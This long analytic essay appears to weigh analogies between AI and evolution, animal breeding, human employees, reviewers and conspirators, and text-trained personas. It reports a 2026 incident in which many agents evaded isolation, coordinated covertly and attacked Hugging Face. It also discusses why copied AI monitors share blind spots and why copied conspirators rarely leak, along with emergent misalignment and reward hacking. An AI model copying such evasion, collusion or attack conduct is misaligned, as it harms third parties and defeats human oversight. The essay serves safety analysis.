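The case for a high p depends on Pope having found the real cause, and another critic of his essay doubted that he had. Animals had ways around the bottleneck long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, and some inherit an environment that earlier generations altered, as beavers do with dams. About a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which suggests a good deal of capacity for learning by imitation. The critic asked why, if passing on more learning was so valuable, evolution had not already made more use of these abilities.

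This critic suggested that the pivotal event might have been the start of culture, a second evolutionary process that ran on human brains and was much faster than biological evolution. In his toy example, repeating exactly the right 128 bits of information casts a spell that makes an animal 50 per cent fitter. Animals may have plenty of capacity to pass on 128 bits without ever finding the right ones. When one does find them, the change is abrupt, but it isn't caused by a wider channel between generations.

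A commenter defended Pope by pointing out that the older channels are much weaker than speech. A beaver that inherits a dam doesn't inherit an understanding of dams, and imitation shows how to do something without explaining why it works. This restores much of Pope's second step if the step means that improvements didn't build up across generations, rather than that all learning was lost. It doesn't explain why improvements started to build up when they did. Another reader asked why humans, who already had culture, made a further jump once enough people with modern behaviour lived together.

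Pope's account explains well why progress was fast once learning could accumulate. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the jump, so a cautious reader might set p somewhat below one and keep a little of evolution's support for the first conclusion.

### Other routes to a sudden jump

If Pope is right about the cause, the genome bottleneck is a critical disanalogy for the first conclusion, because the human jump came from removing an obstacle that gradient descent never had. This only undercuts the argument, since AI capabilities could still jump for other reasons. Pope suggests that AI systems might take over AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both to produce smaller jumps than culture did and to leave more room for experiments along the way.

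Mowshowitz thinks the two routes closely resemble how culture worked in Pope's own account, where people worked out how to teach other people and created material for their children to learn from. Pope rates the resemblance as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering. Neither rating settles how fast AI would progress. Whether automated research will speed up sharply depends on how AI research works and which parts of it AI systems can do.

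Pope and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether alignment would fail during a jump in capabilities. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expected no catastrophic interference between any pair of them. He thought a training method developed for one kind of model would mostly work on the next, after some ordinary engineering. Mowshowitz objected that all of these came from systems of similar ability, whereas the worry is about much more capable systems. Pope said he was claiming only that automated research wouldn't by itself break alignment. His evidence supports that claim for research that resembles what humans have done so far, but supports it less well for advances of a new kind.

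Language models also have a bottleneck. A model can pick up a new fact during a conversation, but its parameters don't change, so it won't have the fact in the next conversation unless a stored record supplies it. The researcher Steven Byrnes has pointed out that language models can't go on learning by themselves without limit, as people can, and he expects a sudden jump if they gain that ability. Pope's fifth step is therefore sounder for what a model learns in training than for what it works out afterwards. The size of the possible jump depends on how much useful learning is now lost when a conversation ends.

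### Byrnes's different criticism

Byrnes also objects to how people usually match the parts of the two cases. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work), he distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer algorithm that edits it. When researchers train a system to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm selects moves based on the screen, and the outer algorithm, usually gradient descent, changes the inner one so that it plays better. In human evolution, the inner algorithm was the brain's and the outer algorithm was natural selection.

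The usual analogy pairs natural selection with gradient descent, and so suggests that an automated search will stumble on a general intelligence as evolution did. Byrnes expects AGI to be a learning algorithm that people write. People invented and programmed the well-known learning algorithms, he argues, and no automated search discovered them. This leads to a different pairing:

| In human evolution | The usual pairing | Byrnes's pairing |
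|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Programmers designing a learning algorithm |
| Learning during a lifetime | Learning by the trained model while it runs | Training |

In the right-hand column, the genome corresponds to the program that developers write, which is also tiny compared with what the system eventually learns. The genome bottleneck therefore becomes a similarity, at least in size. Developers still have an advantage over evolution, because they can keep the learned parameters, examine them and change the training partway through.

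The new pairing doesn't support the argument for a sudden jump. Pope says that people often try to save the evolution analogy by comparing programmers to evolution, and that this fails because the causes that lead a programmer to choose a learning method are so unlike those that shaped the brain. The pairing may better support the conclusion about goals. One writer imagines evolution as a designer who gives people a sense of taste suited to the food around them and a curiosity that gets them to explore their surroundings, but who doesn't foresee ice cream or people staying indoors to explore video games. A developer who chooses a reward may similarly fail to foresee what a system will learn from it.

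Language models don't fit neatly into either column. People wrote the training algorithm, but gradient descent produced the procedure by which a trained model learns from examples in its prompt. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes the suggestion that this is a tenuous parallel to how evolution produced brains.

### What the bottleneck does to the conclusion about goals

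*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, sets out the argument for the second conclusion in three steps. Evolution is analogous to the loss function that developers train a model on. Humans don't want to minimise the loss that evolution imposed on them. Therefore AI systems won't want to minimise theirs.

At least two things could connect the first two steps to the third. One is that evolution had no way to give people the goal. A gene can make sugar taste good, but it is hard to see how a stretch of DNA could make every adult, in every environment, want something as abstract as genetic fitness, a concept that nobody had until modern times. The essay argues that since this task may be impossible, evolution's failure at it is very weak evidence that we would fail by training a brain directly. A fair comparison would be with developers who tried to produce a well-behaved AI only by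 choosing its architecture and hyperparameters, which nobody is trying to do. The genome bottleneck is therefore a disanalogy that breaks this connection, because a language model has a concept of genetic fitness, or of human welfare, and gradient descent can adjust how that concept affects its behaviour.

The other connection is that selection responds to what a creature does, not why it does it. A commenter on the essay made this point without mentioning evolution, arguing that you can't tell from a complicated system's low loss how the system achieves it, so you can't safely infer what it will do in conditions unlike those of training. Suppose developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests, and only correct code passes during training. A model that aims at correct code and a model that aims at passing tests earn the same reward. Being able to adjust every parameter doesn't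 help the developers choose between the two models until they find a case in which the models behave differently.

Because this connection still holds, the bottleneck only weakens the second conclusion, lowering t in the earlier formula without bringing it to zero. One strong reason why evolution missed its target doesn't apply to AI training, which removes much of the support for expecting a mismatch as large as ours. Developers can also add the missing test cases, which natural selection couldn't do. But they may not think of the right ones, and the essay accepts the weak claim that a selection process can produce goals that differ from its criterion.

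Pope has a further objection to the second conclusion, which is that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. Humans learn throughout their lives, so Pope sees modern humans as the same kind of system as their ancestors, started afresh and trained on different data. People often describe them instead as a system that was trained in one environment and misbehaved when deployed in another. On Pope's account, the differences between ancestral and modern humans are unsurprising and are no evidence of how a single trained model will behave when its surroundings change.

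This did not reassure Mowshowitz. He argued that if the result depends so heavily on the data and conditions of each run, developers who keep training more capable systems in new ways and on new data should expect new results. Pope was baffled by this objection because he couldn't see where a system's alignment could come from other than its training data and conditions.

Pope is right about learned behaviour, since people who grow up with supermarkets learn their behaviour in the modern environment, not the ancestral one. His account fits the built-in rewards less well, because modern children inherit them from ancestors who lived in the old environment. The taste for sugar evolved among people who had no ice cream, and it persists now that ice cream is everywhere. Evolution therefore still provides an example of something shaped in one setting and used in another, but the example concerns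 a fixed reward rather than learned behaviour. It bears most directly on developers who keep using an old reward for a system in new circumstances.

### Selective breeding

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for training because developers can shape training deliberately. MacAskill made much the same point in his review. Christiano prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, those humans would quite likely stay that way across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and cleverest of them gradually took over the breeding, he thinks it might keep working until far beyond present human abilities.

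The counteranalogy to selective breeding corrects a flaw in natural selection as a model of training. *The Selfish Machine* notes that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism evolves only under specific conditions. A breeder, by contrast, can reward gentleness whether or not it would help an animal in the wild.

A later LessWrong post develops the comparison with breeding, using dogs as its example. Over some ten thousand years with humans, dogs have acquired smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Dogs of many recent breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The post argues that training should do better still, because gradient descent adjusts every parameter on every example, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to turn up. It also argues that breeding is in one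 respect a better analogy than human learning. A person's built-in rewards are fixed, and some of them reward cruelty, but breeders and developers can choose what to reward.

Breeding has gone wrong too. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, gives two cases. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate one another's larvae, not the insects that bred less that one might have hoped for. Selecting the hens that laid most in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only a breeder who hasn't thought carefully about what the selection rewards. Her reply relies partly on hindsight, but breeders improve by learning from such results, and AI developers can likewise try again after a bad result if it isn't a disaster.

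A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, cited tigers as a reason for doubt. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. Selection acted on the differences the prey could see and left the rest free to vary. Developers may have similar blind spots, and a model may be free to vary in many more ways than a dog, which was bred from wolves with well-known traits.

Doomimir's reply that matters most for the counteranalogy is that parental love once tracked genetic fitness closely, but the link has weakened in industrial societies. This is because people have many more ways to help those they love, and most of these don't affect how many copies of their genes survive. He expects the link to break entirely if people could ever move their minds onto computers. Dogs have never been through such a change. They live in houses that humans own and eat food that humans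 buy, so they have rarely been in situations where they could do much better by being unfriendly.

The success of breeding therefore supports the claim that careful selection produces the wanted behaviour in conditions like those in which the breeder selected. It gives much less support to the claim that the behaviour will last when a system gains far more options. The LessWrong post partly concedes this with its hypothetical superintelligent dogs, which replace humans with owners who love them more and play with them better. Simplicia is more hopeful and expects dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty to remain roughly loyal as they become more intelligent than us, though no breeder has tested this.

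Her answer about humans is better. She thinks aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about gene frequencies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have predicted ice cream or sucralose. Both can be true, because it is much easier to predict that people will still like sweet things than to predict what they will invent. If developers can predict the general kind of goals a system will have, they can choose its training accordingly, even if they can't foresee what it will do with new options.

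### Is natural selection a kind of gradient descent?

Defenders of the evolution analogy sometimes respond to the whole list of differences with a mathematical argument. One claimed in an online discussion that, under simplifying assumptions, mutation followed by selection is equivalent to a small, approximate gradient step.

The toy network with the loss (w − 3)² shows the idea. Start again at w = 1, where the loss is 4 and its slope is −4, but let the network reproduce instead of using gradient descent. Half its offspring have w = 0.9 and half have w = 1.1, with losses of 4.41 and 3.61. Define fitness as 10 minus the loss, and let each kind survive in proportion to its fitness, which is 5.59 for the first and 6.39 for the second. The average w among the survivors is then

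(0.9 × 5.59 + 1.1 × 6.39) ÷ (5.59 + 6.39) ≈ 1.0067.

The population has moved towards 3, although no mutation was aimed there. Gradient descent with a step size of about 0.00167 would have moved w by the same amount. For small mutations in general,

change in the average ≈ (variance of the mutations ÷ fitness) × slope of fitness.

Here that is (0.01 ÷ 6) × 4, which is again about 0.0067. A steeper slope produces a larger change, as in gradient descent.

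A critic in the discussion denied that this kind of result shows natural selection and gradient descent to be equivalent, because their random variation and step sizes follow different patterns. He also expected the population to split into separate groups in a model with many parameters, while gradient descent follows a single path. The defender answered that popular variants of gradient descent change the step size too, and that a second version of his model avoids splitting by assuming that the population keeps mixing. He admitted that he hadn't shown the random variation to be the same.

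If he is right, the analogy shouldn't be dismissed just because mutation is random and gradient descent is directed, since selection gives random mutations a direction on average. It would also be more reasonable to expect both processes to end up with whatever scores well, whether or not anyone wanted it.

The mathematics wouldn't remove the genome bottleneck. It treats the genome as a set of parameters with a fixed fitness for each setting, but the bottleneck lies between the genome and what an adult has learned, as a second critic in the same discussion objected. The defender replied that when developers train one model on another's ratings, the rating model is a little like the brain's built-in rewards, and developers control the trained model less directly than it seems. This is a fair point about goals, because the rating model may reward the wrong things. But it doesn't support the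 argument for a sudden jump, because the trained model still keeps what it learns in its parameters.

If the mathematics failed, that wouldn't refute the conclusion about goals either. Two procedures can differ in every step and still share the weakness of rewarding results without checking motives. Researchers can also study selection without a genome bottleneck by mutating a neural network's parameters directly and keeping the versions that score best. If these networks often pursued the wrong thing in new settings, that would be better evidence about trained AI than any from human history, because the selection would act on the same parameters that gradient descent adjusts.

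## Copying, parallel instances and speed

A trained model is a file, so anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model in many places. People who compare AI systems with human employees, researchers, citizens or conspirators therefore often hear the reply that nobody can copy a human being.

That reply tends to conflate three differences. Developers can copy a trained system at little cost, they can run many instances of it (separate runs of the same model) at the same time, and each instance may work faster than a person.

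Suppose a job takes one person 1,000 hours. If the job splits into 100 independent pieces, 100 instances working at human speed finish it in 10 hours. If every step depends on the one before, 99 of those instances are useless, but a single instance working 100 times as fast still finishes in 10 hours. Copying means that the developer pays for the training only once and that all 100 instances have the same skills and faults, but it doesn't by itself shorten either job.

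In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what the economy would look like if engineers could make "ems", human brains scanned and run on computers. He estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), also treat copying and speed separately. They believe digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people. Copying and speed both need hardware, so a developer who is short of it has to choose between more instances and faster ones.

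### Employees

FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading AI developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that most of these workers will not eat or sleep. The comparison to a workforce suggests that a developer will gain roughly what a company would by hiring that many people.

Copying strengthens this argument's claim about cost. In a hypothetical case, a company that trains 1,000 people at $100,000 each spends $100 million. A developer that spends $100 million training one model and runs 1,000 copies also spends $100,000 per copy. If it runs a million copies, the training costs $100 per copy.

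Hanson expects copying to push almost all em wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Human experts earn high pay because they are scarce, but an employer who needs another expert em can copy one. So we can't infer the price of expert AI work from experts' salaries, unless one company owns the only model that can do the work and charges accordingly. Speed makes little difference, since a faster em also needs more hardware.

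Copying also changes the risk of a bad hire. Suppose that 1 per cent of job applicants would steal from their employer, and that interviews can't identify them. A company that hires 1,000 people can expect about ten thieves. Now suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of having learned to steal. A company that runs 1,000 copies can also expect ten thieves, but it has a 99 per cent chance of having none and a 1 per cent chance of having 1,000. Requiring two signatures on every payment works well in the first company but not in the second, where both signatories would be thieves if either one was. This risk comes from copying rather than the size of the workforce, because 1,000 different models could work at the same time without creating it.

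### Reviewers

Larger committees have the same weakness as two signatures. People often trust a committee more than any of its members because the others usually outvote a member who makes a mistake. Someone might infer that a developer can make AI review reliable by having five instances check each piece of work and taking the majority verdict.

Suppose that each reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are wrong about the same case is

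10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86 per cent. The three terms give the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five are wrong. But if the reviewers are copies that always err together, the majority is wrong whenever any one of them is, which is 10 per cent of the time. The committee is then no better than a single reviewer, and a unanimous verdict is worth no more than one opinion.

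Real reviewers fall between these extremes. Suppose that in some share of cases all the reviewers reach the same verdict for the same reason, and that in the rest they judge independently. Each is still wrong 10 per cent of the time:

| Share of cases in which the reviewers judge as one | Wrong majority, five reviewers | Wrong majority, eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 0.03% |
| A fifth | 2.7% | 2.0% |
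| Half | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding six reviewers helps a lot in the first row but hardly at all in the others, because extra votes can't correct a mistake that all the reviewers share.

Human committees don't belong in the first row either, since their members may have read the same textbooks or defer to the same chairman. Copies of a model don't always belong in the last row, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. A vote among copies will therefore remove some careless mistakes, but not a blind spot that they all acquired in training.

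A human committee is reliable because its members make different mistakes, and copying removes the main reason to expect different mistakes from AI reviewers. Copying is therefore an undercutting defeater for the inference from the reliability of human committees to that of AI review. A single AI reviewer might be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, but a developer would have to establish that by testing the reviewer, not by counting its copies' votes. The developer could restore some of the independence by using differently trained models or adding checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Running the reviewers faster wouldn't help, because they would get through more work but make the same mistakes.

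Copies may also favour each other. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and expects favouritism within clans to cause more trouble than favouritism within families does now. He thinks it could make professional experts so unreliable that ems would depend on them less.

### Researchers

If 1,000 human researchers would speed up a field, 100,000 AI researchers of the same ability should speed it up more, and faster ones even more. Running them takes computing power that a laboratory could use for experiments, but the laboratory decides how to divide that power, so having the option of more workers shouldn't leave it worse off. The comparison supports an a fortiori argument that research will speed up, but it doesn't show that 100 times as many researchers will produce 100 times as much.

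Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 thinking and writing code and 40 waiting for experiments. If they work ten times as fast, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 days. At 100 times the speed it takes just under 41 days, and it can never take less than 40, however fast they work. Parallel instances can be limited by compute instead. Ten teams could pursue ten projects at once, but if the laboratory has enough compute for only four experiments at a time, six teams must wait. Copies may also tend to think of the same experiments, so adding a hundredth copy could contribute less than adding a person with different ideas.

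Hanson likewise argues that the speed of ems should not by itself raise economic growth much. He expects an em economy to double every few weeks, but one of his main reasons is that factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

Laboratories have quickly increased their use of AI workers. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) in a single set of tests, though these agents were being evaluated and were not doing the company's research. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. We can't tell from spending alone how much of this increase comes from more instances and how much from faster or more expensive ones.

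Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether such workers could make AI progress feed on itself. Better AI helps find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. They ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their answer multiplies three quantities:

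return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year and they assume that the effort behind them has also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the last quantity at about 6.5 on that scale. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

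The evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

But that 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing. If it had risen steadily from zero, the gain from the latest point would be nearly twice the average, enough to cross the threshold. They also think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain was only twofold, the average is about 4 per cent, and even twice that falls short. The calculation can't settle whether the loop is about to sustain itself, but it shows that the answer depends on the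 current gain per point.

Several shortages could keep the loop weak, including a lack of:

- human labour, if AI can't do some part of the research, such as judging which ideas are promising;
- compute for experiments, which along with other preliminary training took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite;
- compute for running the AI researchers themselves, although OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months;
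- compute for training, since some better algorithms pay off only in larger models;
- good data.

Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only one part of the work. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half the compute. If AI researchers make one 1,000 times as efficient and can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress is fast until the unimproved part uses most of the compute.

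Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the evidence for any one of these obstacles was not overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another theoretical paper, warns against judging from the pace of progress alone, because progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

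### Citizens

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if some digital minds had moral status, so that their interests mattered for their own sake. Many people think each citizen should have one vote, and some favour a basic income for everyone. If we extend both rules to digital minds by analogy, whoever can make the most copies wins the elections and collects most of the payments.

If a country divides $100 billion equally among 10 million people, each gets $10,000. If 990 million digital minds join them and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $100, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a person.

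Giving each person one vote works partly because nobody can quickly create voters who share their opinions. Copying removes this condition and so defeats the inference from people to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop anyone winning an election by creating "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share a single vote with the copies. The objection is therefore to easy copying rather than to digital minds in general. A country with many digital minds could still give each of them one vote if they were all different and took decades to raise.

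Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, we must either change the voting rule or regulate the production. Hanson also thinks that one vote per em would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Speed also creates a separate problem, since a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 4,000 years between elections held four years apart.

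None of these three differences shows that a copy matters less than an original. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. The differences do affect how large the claims are. Copying and parallel running enlarge the combined claim of a group, while speed enlarges the claim of one individual, who can fit more life into a year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur this distinction. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a single being unusually good at turning resources into well-being, but the first route they give to it is that digital minds could be very numerous.

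It is also unclear how many citizens a set of copies contains. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or the same person running twice. Their later paper suggests that related instances could share rights and responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* calls parts of this approach "too anthropomorphic", on the ground that ideas modelled on human rights won't survive such a change. For voting, at least, the analogy with human citizens fails before anyone has to count the copies.

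### Conspirators

Large human conspiracies tend to fail because members quarrel, lose their nerve or talk. The same may not be true of thousands of AI instances working together against their developers' wishes, because copies might all make the same decision. Suppose each member of a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that none of 700 members does so is less than 0.1 per cent (0.99⁷⁰⁰) if they decide independently, but 99 per cent if they are copies that would all make the same decision.

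Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. He also doesn't expect short-lived copies to resist being switched off. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, argues that switching them off could be a huge source of conflict, since each copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. Some found a way to exchange messages, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found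 that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board at its height, more than 90 per cent took part.

The agents divided up the work, and a few assigned tasks to the others. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tests, because the results would be useful to the rest. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of what the group did, even with much more time.

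The agents also had problems familiar from human organisations. They duplicated each other's work, ignored requests to wait and, in at least one case, apparently overwrote something another agent was using. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. Ems in Hanson's world can usually verify whom they are dealing with, but these agents often couldn't. Copies have little basis for trusting each other if they can't confirm that they are copies.

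For questions about coordination, it is reasonable to treat copies as separate workers. They had different tasks and different information, and one agent learned what another had found only by reading a message. They also needed managers, which would be hard to explain if all the copies were one mind.

It is harder to say whether the agents decided as separately as 700 people would. About 95 per cent of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were instances of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 90 per cent participated, as we would expect if copies make similar choices. But the agents were also in similar situations. Many had received a test they could not pass honestly, and they were reading the same messages. The agents on the board were also a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and one researcher told the investigators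 that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Any of these factors could have raised the participation rate, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. To separate the causes, we would need a comparison with agents from many different models in the same situation.

The incident also doesn't show whether any of the agents had interests that matter morally, or motives like those of human conspirators. We can treat instances as separate workers to predict what they will do without having to give them separate votes.

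The attack weakens the reassuring argument from human conspiracies, because mistrust and confusion didn't stop it. Wijk and colleagues report that it wound down after many of the agents stopped running at once, probably because some outside process ended them, and that Hugging Face later shut out the rest. The number of instances made the group harder to supervise, since nobody could have read all the records in the time available. The attack also began within three days of the first message on the board, which left little time for quarrels and leaks to disrupt it.

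The investigators needed AI agents to help read the records and used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is close to having copies review copies, although most of the records came from the other model. The reviewing agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. A model that reads long documents poorly might make the same errors even when reviewing a different model's records, so this is only weak evidence of shared blind spots. It is still a good reason not to count a second instance of the same model as an independent check.

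### The differences set against the conclusions

Each entry in this table considers one difference by itself, as far as possible:

| Conclusion drawn from the human case | Copying | Parallel instances | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI workers will cost as much as human experts | Defeats | Neutral | Neutral |
| A large AI workforce will contain only a few bad workers | Defeats | Neutral | Neutral |
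| A committee of AI reviewers will be more reliable than one | Defeats | Neutral | Neutral |
| More researchers will speed up research | Strengthens | Strengthens | Strengthens |
| Research output will grow in proportion to the work done | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Every mind with moral status should have one vote | Defeats | Neutral | Weakens |
| Minds with the same experiences have the same moral status | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
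| A large conspiracy will fall apart | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |

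## Language models trained on human text

Users often try to predict a language model's behavior as they would a person's. If it sounds frustrated with a task, they expect careless work, and if it has been honest with them so far, they expect it to stay honest. These arguments use human psychology as the source of the analogy, mainly because pretraining taught the model to predict what people write. Someone who compares AI with aliens has to treat the same fact as a difference, since aliens have not learned from human text.

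### Three claims that need separate support

An actor playing a drunk slurs his words even though he is sober. Someone who knows how drunk people talk can predict his performance quite well. But that knowledge doesn't help them judge whether he can drive home, and it stops being useful when the fire alarm goes off and he walks briskly to the exit.

Arguments from human psychology to language models can go wrong in the same ways, because they may depend on any of these claims:

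- Models behave like people.
- The processes that produce this behaviour are like those in people.
- Models will go on behaving like people in new conditions.

Different conclusions need different claims:

| Conclusion about a model | Human-like behaviour | Human-like processes | Human-like behaviour in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will answer a familiar kind of survey question as people do | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
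| Its account of how it reached an answer is as reliable as a person's | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| It feels pain when it describes pain | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| It has been kind so far and will stay kind once it has real power | Needed | Helpful | Needed |

Showing that models and brains work differently therefore greatly weakens the conclusion about pain but does not weaken the one about surveys. Similar processes would help support the conclusion about kindness, because they would be a reason to expect similar behaviour in untested situations.

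### Characters learned from text

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, so words such as "believes" and "wants" describe the character and not the program. They illustrate the difference with twenty questions, which a model can play much as a person would but by a different process. A person thinks of an object before the questions start. A model may reply that it has thought of one without having settled on anything, and if the user regenerates its last answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

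Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea into a theory that makes predictions. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mostly discuss. On their account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas. For example, to continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend has applied for, it has to represent what he wants. Post-training, the further training that turns the model into a product, then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant and which is mainly what users talk to.

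The account explains some odd behaviour. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to make such claims, but the claims make sense if the model draws on human characters to write the Assistant's lines.

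These cases support the claim that models behave like people, but they also count against applying human psychology to them in a simple way. A colleague who tells you he is wearing a blazer almost certainly owns one.

Some of the characters aren't human either. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a thought about its secret goal, it completed the thought by saying the goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would have encouraged the answer. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to a model's pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better.

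So the characters in the training text would be a better source for the analogy than human psychology. The two largely match where writers portray people accurately and the model draws on those portrayals, but they differ where it draws on villains, advertisements or robots from science fiction.

### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence for characters comes from experiments in which training a model on one narrow bad habit changes its behaviour elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

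Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would write such code. Someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. With invented numbers, suppose that the model starts by giving 1 per cent probability to a malicious programmer and 99 per cent to a well-meaning one. The malicious programmer puts a flaw in half of his programs, and the well-meaning one makes such a mistake in 5 per cent of hers. Each flawed program then makes malice ten times as likely relative to good intentions:

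| Flawed programs seen | Odds of malice | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

If the user has asked for flawed code, both programmers would supply it, so the odds should stay at 1 to 99 however many examples the model is trained on. Consistent with this, when researchers trained models on the same flawed code but changed the prompts so that the user requested it, the broad misalignment didn't appear. This is hard to explain if flawed code is simply a harmful influence, because the code was the same in both cases.

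The calculation is too simple to describe training accurately. It implies that malice would be nearly certain after 6,000 examples, yet the trained GPT-4o usually gave acceptable answers. A malicious character might hide its malice most of the time, but Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to say that further training only updates on evidence about a character.

Researchers have also looked for the characters inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in the misaligned versions. Strengthening the pattern made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control character traits and calls them loosely analogous to parts of the brain.

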